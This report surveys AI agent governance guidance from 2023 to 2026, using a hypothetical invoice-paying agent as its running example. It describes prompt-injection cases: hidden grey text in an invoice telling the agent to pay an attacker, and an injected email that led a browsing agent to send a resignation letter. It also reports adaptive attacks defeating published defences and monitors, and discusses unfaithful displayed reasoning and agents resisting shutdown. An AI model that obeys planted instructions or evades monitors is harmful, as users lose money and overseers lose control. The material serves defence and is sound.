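# Best practice for AI agents: how it has changed since 2023, what is agreed and what is disputed

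## What an AI agent is and who writes guidance for it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions through tools to reach a goal someone has set for it. It can run code, send messages, change files or make payments, and may take dozens of these actions in a row with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI published the first list of practices for running agents safely in December 2023, and AI companies, standards bodies and governments have been adding to this advice and rewriting it since.

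The word "agent" is used loosely, and Staufer and colleagues screened products for four properties rather than choose an existing definition. An agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in the world as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions. The US government's definition is simpler. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), defines "SI agents" as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on their own toward a specified goal.

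US federal documents have used "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" since autumn 2026. President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI under the new name, so an "SI agent" is an AI agent.

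### How the loop works

A hypothetical furniture maker with about two hundred suppliers uses an AI agent to process their invoices. The agent reads the suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the company's purchase orders and pays the ones that match.

An agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both call it the "harness". A tool is a program that the scaffold runs when the model calls it. The invoice agent has four tools, which search the mailbox, open attachments, look up purchase orders and send payments.

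*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invoice agent works the same way. A clerk types a request to pay last week's invoices. The scaffold combines this request with its standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the clerk or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of the mailbox. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The prompt now contains an email from a timber merchant asking for €4,180. The model requests the matching purchase order, and the scaffold fetches it and adds that too. The amounts match, so the model requests a payment, and the scaffold adds the bank's confirmation to the prompt. The cycle ends when the model replies without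 requesting a tool call, in this case with a message telling the clerk that eleven invoices were paid and two are in doubt.

Nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance, which is how an agent differs from an ordinary payment script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* bases its definition on the same difference and gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks the traveller whether it may look up the expense policy before trying again.

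All the information the model has about the job is in the prompt, which keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and that every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. When Codex nears that limit, it replaces the history with a shorter version. The model may then receive a remark the clerk made two hours earlier ("hold anything from the Leeds warehouse") only in condensed form, or not at all.

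A chatbot built on the same model could read the same email and misread €418 as €4,180, but the company would lose money only if the clerk believed the figure and typed it into the bank's website. The invoice agent sends the money itself. Staufer and colleagues also distinguish chatbots, which often do harm when people act on their output, from agents, which can do harm directly. The distinction isn't perfect, since a chatbot can mislead or distress a reader who never acts on its output. But it explains why guidance for agents covers access and permissions at length, and the wording of answers comparatively little.

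### One attack and four safeguards

Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. For example, someone sends the furniture maker an invoice with an instruction added in pale grey type for any AI system handling the file to skip the order check and immediately pay the account listed below. A human clerk would find this bizarre, but the scaffold puts the file's contents in the same prompt as the company's own rules, and the model processes it all as one sequence. Bolin describes labels in the Codex prompt that mark some items as carrying more weight than others. These labels help, but they don't ensure that the model will ignore an injected instruction. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for them, but it doesn't guarantee its customers protection.

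Much of the standard advice therefore aims to limit what a fooled or mistaken agent can do. The oldest idea is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The idea long predates agents. NIST's security glossary entry *least privilege* draws on a 2015 government document and already covers "processes acting on behalf of users". The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders, but not to edit them or open the payroll. Companies tend to grant more access than this because it saves trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies of four allied countries, describes a procurement agent whose broad access lets an intruder approve payments.

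An allowlist is a list of permitted tools, sites or actions; everything not on it is refused. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict one, where possible, for an agent's access to networks. The furniture maker could keep an allowlist of its suppliers' verified bank accounts. Then the grey line in the invoice fails even if the model follows it, because the payment tool uses ordinary code to check the account number against the list, and the model can't change the result. The list won't catch an inflated bill from a genuine supplier. It also gives attackers a reason to target whoever adds new accounts.

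A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The invoice agent could open attachments in one to keep a malicious file from damaging anything outside it. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. The one Bolin describes applies only to Codex's own tool for running commands, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox doesn't help with payments, because a payment has to reach an outside system to go through.

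That leaves human approval, which requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic lets users of its apps set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The furniture maker might always allow reading the mailbox, require approval for payments above €1,000 and block changes to supplier records.

### Five levels of autonomy

How often the agent should turn to the clerk is a separate matter from what it is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the role left to the user. Applied to the invoice agent, the levels look like this:

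| Level | User's role | What the invoice agent does | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Extracts a figure or suggests a step when the clerk asks | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the clerk | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the clerk's knowledge, such as whether a late delivery earns a discount | Pauses it and requests changes, perhaps with no means of taking over |
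| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs a signature | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the log and can press an emergency off switch |

The model and the tools can be identical in all five rows. Feng and colleagues stress that a very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy because its developer makes it consult the user before each step, while a weak one can run alone on a simple job. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but uses it all day unsupervised has high autonomy, though it can do very little. The furniture maker can therefore reduce a risk either by taking away the payment tool or by leaving it in place and requiring the agent to ask first.

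*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, reports that the scale Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 ties autonomy more closely to capability, with higher levels becoming possible as AI advances. The two views are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy is possible and the developer chooses a level within that limit. Feng's version is more useful for writing guidance because it describes something a developer or deployer can decide. The labels are easy to confuse because "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of the 2023 scale but the user's role at level 3 of Feng's.

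Engineers have long used such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build in-house, adopts Feng's five levels and traces the approach to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use belong to the same line of work.

An agent's autonomy level is a poor measure of risk by itself. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. If a clerk approves sixty payment requests every morning without reading them, a nominally level 4 agent is operating at close to level 5. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent this rubber-stamping and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

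### Who is involved, and who writes the rules

The developer builds the model or the agent, and these are often two different companies. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini. The deployer puts the agent to work in an organisation or product, as the furniture maker does. The user gives the agent tasks, as the clerk does. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI, so a purchasing agent that sends the invoice agent a request is its user. The agent also affects outsiders, above all the suppliers, who depend on it for their money and never agreed to deal with it. They may not know it exists, since most of the agents in the Index don't disclose by default that they are AI.

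The division of responsibility among these parties is not yet settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks. Its list of parties does not include outsiders, although the joint practices of NIST, NSA and CISA include coordination with affected parties after an incident.

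The documents that address these parties differ greatly in how binding they are. A company policy binds at most the company that wrote it, which can rewrite it at will. It influences others when they imitate it, and companies sometimes say they want this. In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, Anthropic says it hopes to help establish emerging standards.

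Government guidance reaches further but is not compulsory. NIST, NSA and CISA describe their ten practices as voluntary. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends measures to companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Ignoring such guidance does not itself break the law, though a customer may write the recommendations into a contract. Comments from a regulator that already enforces a law deserve closer reading, because they are a clue to how it will apply that law. *Agentic AI*, on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, lists the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities among those that have commented on agents.

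A technical standard is a specification precise enough to check products against. Following one is normally voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it or products can't work together without it. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools and data, began at Anthropic, which later donated it to a foundation so that no single company would own it. A tool vendor can ignore the protocol without being fined, but agents that rely on it can't use the vendor's tool. A law applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and carries penalties.

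### Settled, disputed, adopted

Guidance for agents comes from many authors of very different standing, so one company's habit can look like consensus. In this report, a practice is settled if developers, standards bodies and governments all recommend it, even in different words, and no major document opposes it. Least privilege is a likely candidate because NIST defines it, several governments recommend it for agents, and Anthropic urges its customers to think hard about the tools, data and permissions they grant.

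A practice is disputed if major documents conflict over it, or if they all recommend it but leave the decisive detail open. The second case is easy to overlook because the documents seem to agree. For example, ten documents might advise the furniture maker to require human approval for "important" payments. If none of them helps the company decide whether €1,000 is important, they agree mostly in wording, and each reader will build something different.

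Some ideas fit neither test because too few institutions have taken a position. These are proposals until developers, standards bodies and governments take them up or reject them. For example, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and certifies the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer has to renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change.

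A practice is recommended when documents advise it and adopted when products and organisations use it, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Adoption is much harder to observe. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, without testing the products, and found nothing public for more than half of the safety-related entries. They record these entries as "none found" and reserve "none" for a confirmed absence. A developer may have a good safeguard and never mention it. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single trade, so it would not include a product like the invoice agent.

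## December 2023 to 2024: the first list of practices and its open questions

OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, when there was little guidance on agents. In this white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed seven practices and listed 35 open questions about how to carry them out. They offered the practices as building blocks for a later agreement, and wanted the questions answered before anyone codified the practices.

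The agents of the time were weak. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk given four months after the white paper, Shavit (2024) described an agent whose user told it to optimise its own code. It started a second agent with the same instructions, which started a third, and none of them did any work. The white paper mainly addressed the systems its authors expected next. It treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree, which rises with the difficulty of an agent's goals, the complexity of its surroundings, its ability to cope with surprises and how long it can work unsupervised.

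### Why each party needed its own duties

In the white paper's main example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked purchases the user hadn't approved, the user could have declined to let the agent buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on someone who couldn't have prevented the purchase. Shavit worried in the talk that when everyone could have acted, nobody in particular has a reason to fix the problem.

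"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposed agreeing in advance on what a prudent developer, deployer and user should each do. After an accident, an investigator could then ask who had skipped a step that would have prevented it. The paper said at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm caused by an AI agent. Shavit mentioned a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, and lost.

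An agreed baseline could feed into regulation, insurance contracts or a court's view of reasonable care. Shavit and colleagues did not strongly recommend any of these, and they expected the division of duties to vary. For example, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, and more on the company when it sells the same agent to patients as an app.

The scheme's weakness is that a duty must be specific before anyone can be shown to have breached it. "Test the agent thoroughly" is too vague to settle a dispute between the furniture maker and its software supplier, so the open questions matter as much as the practices.

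Shavit's white paper assigns most of the seven practices to the "system deployer", its term for whoever builds and runs the software around the model. A firm that sold the invoice agent would therefore share that role with the furniture maker.

### Before the agent acts: testing, limits and defaults

The first practice is to judge whether an agent suits the task. The deployer or the user should check that it works reliably across the conditions it will meet. This is harder than testing a chatbot because small error rates compound over a long job. If the invoice agent handles thirteen invoices in four steps each, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, it completes the whole batch without an error only about 59% of the time (0.99^52). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 95%.

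One partial solution is to test the subtasks separately. An early customer of OpenAI did this with an agent for troubleshooting cloud services, writing separate tests for information gathering, calculation and reasoning. The furniture maker could likewise test how well its agent reads amounts and finds purchase orders, starting with the steps that lead directly to a payment. But an agent that does each step well may still combine them badly. The paper found few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, for example on last year's invoices with the payment tool disconnected. Even this will miss rare events, such as two suppliers merging and sending bills under a new name. The paper left open what counts as "sufficient" evaluation and which tests the model's developer owes to everyone downstream. Until this was settled, it advised deployers and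 users to rely more on other safeguards, especially human approval.

The second practice is to limit what the agent can do. A deployer can require a person to approve high-stakes actions, forbid some actions, or make the agent "time out" until someone reviews its work and restarts it. The furniture maker could require a signature for large payments, block changes to supplier records, and make its agent stop every two hours for review. Each limit makes the agent less useful, and approval achieves little unless the clerk has enough context and time to judge each request.

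Shavit and colleagues also expected hard-coded limits to become less effective as agents improved, because an agent can get someone else to carry out a forbidden action. If the furniture maker's agent could send email, it could ask a bookkeeper to make a payment it was not allowed to make itself. They suggested strict controls on network traffic and perhaps a sandbox, though they doubted that existing sandboxes would contain a very capable agent.

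The paper's main open question about approval was how to decide which actions need it, given how reliable the agent has proved at the task. This was not yet pressing for payments in April 2024, when Shavit believed that no OpenAI system could start a transaction without a review. By early 2026, the question of which actions need approval had become one of the main disputes about agents.

The third practice covers what an agent should do when its instructions don't address a situation. Users never state all their preferences, so developers should train agents to assume some common-sense ones, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". When an agent has no specific information about a user's preferences, it should reach its goal in the least disruptive way, and when it is unsure what the user wants, it should ask. Users could override most defaults by telling the agent.

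Spending money is the invoice agent's job, so a more useful default would be to hold any invoice that doesn't clearly match an order. But suppose the clerk has told it to clear the backlog by Friday and has gone home. The agent will miss the deadline if it asks about every doubtful invoice, but guessing could mean paying a bill twice. Shavit and colleagues asked which defaults developers should instil and how to balance them when they conflict. They also noted that frequent questions can annoy users and draw out sensitive information. It was also unclear who is responsible for a bad default when a deployer uses a model in a way its developer never intended.

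### While it runs: legibility and monitoring

Legibility means letting the user see what the agent is doing and why. Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and the deployer can show the user this reasoning and everything the tools returned. The clerk might read that the agent mistook a delivery note for a second invoice, and stop the agent. She might also notice the grey line of text with the instruction to skip the order check.

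*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* did not treat an agent's displayed reasoning as fully reliable. Early research had found that models sometimes reach an answer without using the reasoning they display. The text can grow to thousands of words per action, and images can carry messages hidden from human readers. Asking the agent afterwards to explain itself doesn't help much, since it is likely to make up a plausible account. The central open question was how to produce an account faithful to the logic the model used. A more contentious one was whether rules should require agents to do all their reasoning and communication with one another in natural language so that people can audit it.

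They also proposed a simpler practice, keeping a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent less than approval does and can cover many more actions, but actions a person sees only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The furniture maker could rely on a ledger for email filing, since a misfiled email is easy to move, but should still approve large payments beforehand because a bank transfer to a fraudster is hard to reverse.

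Few clerks will read the ledger every day, so the fifth practice has a second AI system read it and check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. A monitor for the invoice agent could compare every requested payment with the clerk's instruction and flag any payment to an unfamiliar account. Shavit called this practice in many ways the most promising of the seven.

Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) had already tested a monitor for agents in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*. The monitor, built on GPT-3.5, scored the actions of AutoGPT, an open-source agent, and stopped any that scored too low. To test it, they mixed handwritten unsafe or off-task outputs into records of ordinary runs. The monitor caught 98.3% of the planted outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct. Those are good figures for a small, cheap model, but the planted outputs came from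 only 57 handwritten examples, so the test provides little evidence of how well the monitor would work against attackers who adapt to it.

Shavit and colleagues had the same concern. A malicious invoice that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it, and then nobody learns of the attack. The danger is greatest when both run on similar models. A different or smaller model may avoid some shared faults, but it may also miss misbehaviour that a stronger one would notice. Using the same model as both agent and monitor can double computing costs, which tempts deployers to cut monitoring so they can charge less than their competitors. Shavit and colleagues asked how a deployer can verify that a monitor catches the agent's mistakes, particularly when the two had similar training or the agent is much more capable. They also warned that stored records of users' sessions create privacy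 risks, and that authoritarian governments could use monitoring to control people.

### When something goes wrong: attribution and shutdown

Approval screens won't stop users who intend harm. The sixth practice, attributability, is meant to deter them by making an agent's actions traceable to a person. Each running copy of an agent could have a unique identifier linked to its user, like a business registration. The paper recommends keeping this optional in ordinary life so that it doesn't become a tool of surveillance. A bank or a supplier could still require it where money or private data is involved. For instance, the furniture maker's bank might refuse a payment order until the agent proves who its user is.

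Shavit sketched how an agent could prove its identity. The agent would hold a private key, a secret number that lets it sign messages in a way nobody else can imitate. Someone trustworthy would have to vouch that the key belongs to that agent, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. Criminals have strong reasons to forge such credentials, and banks' identity checks are already hard to run and produce many false alarms. An identifier also doesn't help a victim who never dealt with the agent, such as a company attacked with a program that an agent helped to write. It remained unclear how to make identity verification work in practice and how much of the internet's certificate system could be reused.

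The last practice, interruptibility, is the ability to turn the agent off. Shavit and colleagues called it crude but critical. The user should be able to halt one category of actions at any time, for instance by withdrawing the invoice agent's access to the bank, or end the whole run. The shutdown should also stop every agent that the first one has started.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself do damage. If the clerk halts the invoice agent after seven of eleven payments, a colleague may start again from the top and pay seven suppliers twice. The paper suggested that an agent prepare a fallback before it begins. For the invoice agent, this could be a small program that sends the clerk a list of completed payments if the agent stops. Such fallbacks get harder to maintain as jobs grow more complex, and some might need a second agent to run them. The main open question was how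 to design them for the full range of things an agent might do. In his talk, Shavit conceded that some actions can't be undone. He said an agent should avoid them unless people have decided that its service is too important to interrupt, in which case it would need to be far more reliable.

The paper also considers users who can't or won't stop a harmful agent. The deployer or the company running the computers could stop it instead, and might share responsibility if they failed to act. They would need to know roughly which agents they are hosting, which would reduce privacy.

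OpenAI's white paper says that agents being unable to resist shutdown "could be" an important principle, suggests making graceful shutdown one of the agent's own primary goals, and allows that this may be infeasible in a life-threatening emergency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it more firmly, attributing to OpenAI the claim that agents must be architecturally incapable of blocking a shutdown, enforced by privileges outside the agent's reasoning. The first legal rules still have not solved the engineering problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that existing legal mechanisms for stopping machines suit distributed agents poorly.

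### What the seven practices leave out

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" acknowledges two omissions. None of its seven practices protects an agent against hijacking by attackers, although the paper describes this as a likely significant challenge that would need new practices. It also leaves out how to train a model to follow its user's goals, because the methods were changing too fast to call any of them best. The paper describes the seven practices, even when all are in place, as insufficient for present risks, let alone catastrophic ones.

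The white paper describes effects of agents that don't come from any one party's mistake and would probably need action by whole industries or governments. Competition may push firms to adopt agents before they have checked them properly. If one software company ships an agent's code without human review, its rivals may feel forced to do the same, leaving them all with security flaws they would have preferred to avoid. Agents may displace workers, or make their skills less rare, while the gains go to the people and firms best placed to use agents. Agents may also upset the balance between attack and defence. Human defenders can keep up with cyberattacks partly because the number of human attackers is limited, and agents could increase attacks faster than they strengthen defence.

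Correlated failure is the effect closest to the furniture maker's situation. In the paper's example, a lender's chatbot fails on 1% of loan applications and a few employees handle those. If a fault takes down every chatbot at once, those employees have to handle every application, and lending stops. Companies whose invoice agents run on the same model could all fall for the same malicious invoice in the same week, after each had decided it no longer needed many clerks. A manager would struggle to justify paying spare staff to prepare for an event that has never happened.

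### Making agents visible to outsiders

Several of these ideas depend on someone outside the company being able to see what agents do. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) covers this in more detail. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways of getting it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper is meant for regulators and people who deal with agents, as well as for users.

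An identifier is a mark attached to an agent's output, such as a line of data in the payment request that the invoice agent sends to the bank. Its designer has to choose which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" that lists details such as the agent's permissions, its test results and the people responsible for it. If victims reported a scam, a regulator could match the identifier to the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

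As they describe it, real-time monitoring doesn't have to store any data. A filter in a messaging app can delete an abusive message without keeping a log of the chat, and a monitor could likewise pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it. Monitoring works best when the rules are clear. If agents had identifiers, it could also detect patterns across many of them, such as prices moving together in a way that suggests collusion.

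Logs help people find harms that nobody recognised at the time. Suppose the invoice agent gradually began to pay large suppliers sooner than small ones. No single payment would look wrong, but a year of records would show the pattern. The records may have to outlast the agent, especially if a new agent takes over its work.

These measures reduce privacy. If agents run most of a person's errands, information about the agents is nearly as revealing as information about the person. It is also easier to collect, because one deployer can see all of it. Business customers were already paying for access to models without logging, and European data protection law restricts the collection of personal data. Chan and colleagues recommended collecting data in proportion to risk and giving each investigator only the detail and records that the purpose requires. A researcher might get only summary statistics,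 while an investigator who wants a named user's records would have to show a compelling need.

The other risk is concentration of power. People can run downloadable agents on their own or rented machines, without a deployer. Governments could track these agents through the companies that rent out computing power, or banks and other services could refuse agents that have no identifier. But a few companies dominate the computing market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If banks accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would face strong pressure to choose those deployers, even ones that logged far too much. The paper suggested voluntary standards, free open-source software for issuing identifiers, and requiring identifiers only for the riskiest services. It acknowledged that voluntary standards will not expose people who mean harm, and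 called for more research before anyone put the measures into effect.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) built on the white paper's idea of identifiers. It proposed giving one to each separate session of an AI system and linking it to the sessions that started it, so that police tracing a scam call could work back from the agent on the phone to the one that launched it. The white paper had imagined identifiers containing information about the user, but this paper held that naming the user may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. It also warned of new risks. A criminal could copy an honest user's identifier and get that user accused, and companies could use the extra data to rank people and turn some away unfairly. The paper recommended only limited experiments, in which services might slow down agents without identifiers but would still admit them.

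Others were readier to act. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support standards for agent identifiers. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025) still listed as research questions where to require identifiers and when they should reveal the user's identity. *Governing AI Agents*, a legal analysis from the same month, judged that visibility into agents remained limited.

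### The open questions in 2024

OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023) offered outside researchers grants of $10,000 to $100,000 to work on the white paper's questions. Projects were to last three to eight months, and OpenAI preferred solutions that could influence development within about a year. The grant call condensed the 35 questions into a short entry for each practice. The table paraphrases those entries and adds the parties to whom Shavit mainly assigned each practice in April 2024.

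| Practice | Who should carry it out | Question open in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging suitability | Deployer or user | How can anyone establish that an agent is reliable enough for a particular job? |
| Limiting actions and requiring approval | Deployer | Which actions need explicit approval, and how can the user get enough context to judge them? |
| Setting default behaviour | Developer, partly deployer | Which behaviours and assumptions should agents have by default? |
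| Making activity legible | Deployer | How can the reasoning on display be made faithful to the reasoning used? |
| Automatic monitoring | Deployer, sometimes user | Which failures should a monitor look for, can it withstand attack, and when are people still needed? |
| Attributability | Deployer | How can an agent's identity be verified robustly in practice? |
| Interruptibility | Deployer and user, with developer and computing provider as backups | How can an agent stop in the middle of a job and still leave things in order? |

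## 2025: protecting agents from instructions hidden in what they read

OpenAI's seven practices included no protection against hijacking, and this gap became urgent in 2025, when companies gave ordinary customers agents that browse the web and write code. A browsing agent reads whatever strangers have put online, often while logged in to its user's email or bank. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported within days that users had fooled it with planted instructions. One user hid copy commands behind the buttons of a web page.

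OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more alarming case from the company's own testing. The user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent opened an email that contained planted instructions, followed them, and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation in the user's name. It never wrote the reply. (NIST, NSA and CISA would not call this a "control incident", since that term covers only actions nobody instructed, and here the attacker did.)

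### Why a model follows planted instructions

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He explains the cause of prompt injection by comparing it with the older attack. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can now reliably prevent this by sending their own commands separately from what users enter, so the database never treats that data as a command.

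Language models have no such separation between instructions and data, because rules and invoices reach the model in the same prompt and it only predicts what text comes next. Developers can train a model to usually tell the two apart, but this is much weaker protection than the database has.

David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that they can't fix a language model in the same way and should plan for the remaining risk. OpenAI reached much the same view two weeks later, writing that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OWASP, a software security non-profit, had already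 ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks for language models.

OpenAI and the government agency agree about the problem but differ in emphasis on what to do about it. OpenAI puts most of its effort into making the model harder to fool, while the agency's David C wants ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do.

### Teaching models and filters to resist

The harshest test of the first approach was *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 deal with prompt injection, but a few guard against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

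The original tests had mostly replayed a fixed list of known attacks or used generic attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attackers who adapt. Their programs repeatedly proposed injections, measured how well they worked and revised the best ones. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences by hand.

Three of the defences only change the prompt. One, "prompt sandwiching", repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Another, "spotlighting", uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Three more defences train the model on examples of attacks. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%.

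Four of the defences are filters, separate models that scan text for injections. The adaptive search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The remaining two rely on a test that the attacker doesn't know about. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the text and not from the user. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked and added an instruction to behave normally during summaries.

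Many of the successful injections looked harmless because they presented the attacker's task as a routine step that had to come before the user's. A filter that blocks such text will also block a lot of genuine office documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

These are worst-case figures, because the attackers had ample computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence on each attempt. A fraudster who emails invoices to the furniture maker would have neither advantage. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who learns only whether an injection worked, doesn't know which defence is in place, and can revise the attack over six rounds with a language model's help. When PIGuard protected an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the success rate rose from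 zero for fixed attacks to 28.0% for adapted ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only to 4.6%.

PIGuard and a second filter, ProtectAI, also removed text that agents needed. As a result, agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them.

### What a low success rate means

Newer models are much harder to fool, though the results depend heavily on the setting. Developers now publish figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, listed an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, as VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

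Claude Opus 5, a later model, did far better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model had two additional layers of protection, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, called that model the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported few failures when the attack came directly through the chat, and more when it came through tools and outside content, which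 is how it would reach the invoice agent.

An attacker with a 1% success rate is unlikely to succeed in a single try, but can send many invoices at almost no cost. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Willison (2025), the developer who named prompt injection, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that in application security, "99% is a failing grade".

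Real attempts aren't fully independent. The measured attack success rate against Opus 4.6 more than quadrupled, from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% within 200, but fully independent attempts would have made success practically certain. Apparently some set-ups resist the attack however often the attacker tries, so the formula overstates how much repeated attempts help against one target.

A result of zero failures also calls for careful interpretation. If the 129 browser scenarios were independent trials, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still pass all of them about one time in twenty.

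### Meta's Rule of Two

The second approach assumes that some attack will eventually work. David C advises designers to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier can't make payments from the furniture maker's account, so an agent that has just read a supplier's email shouldn't be able to either.

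Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a checklist. It names three properties an agent can have:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes things or communicates with the outside world.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The reasoning is that the worst attacks require all three, because an injected instruction has to get in, reach something valuable and then have an effect outside.

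The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads suppliers' emails (A), it can see the purchase orders and the company's mailbox (B), and it sends payments (C). The furniture maker has to supervise it or remove one of these properties.

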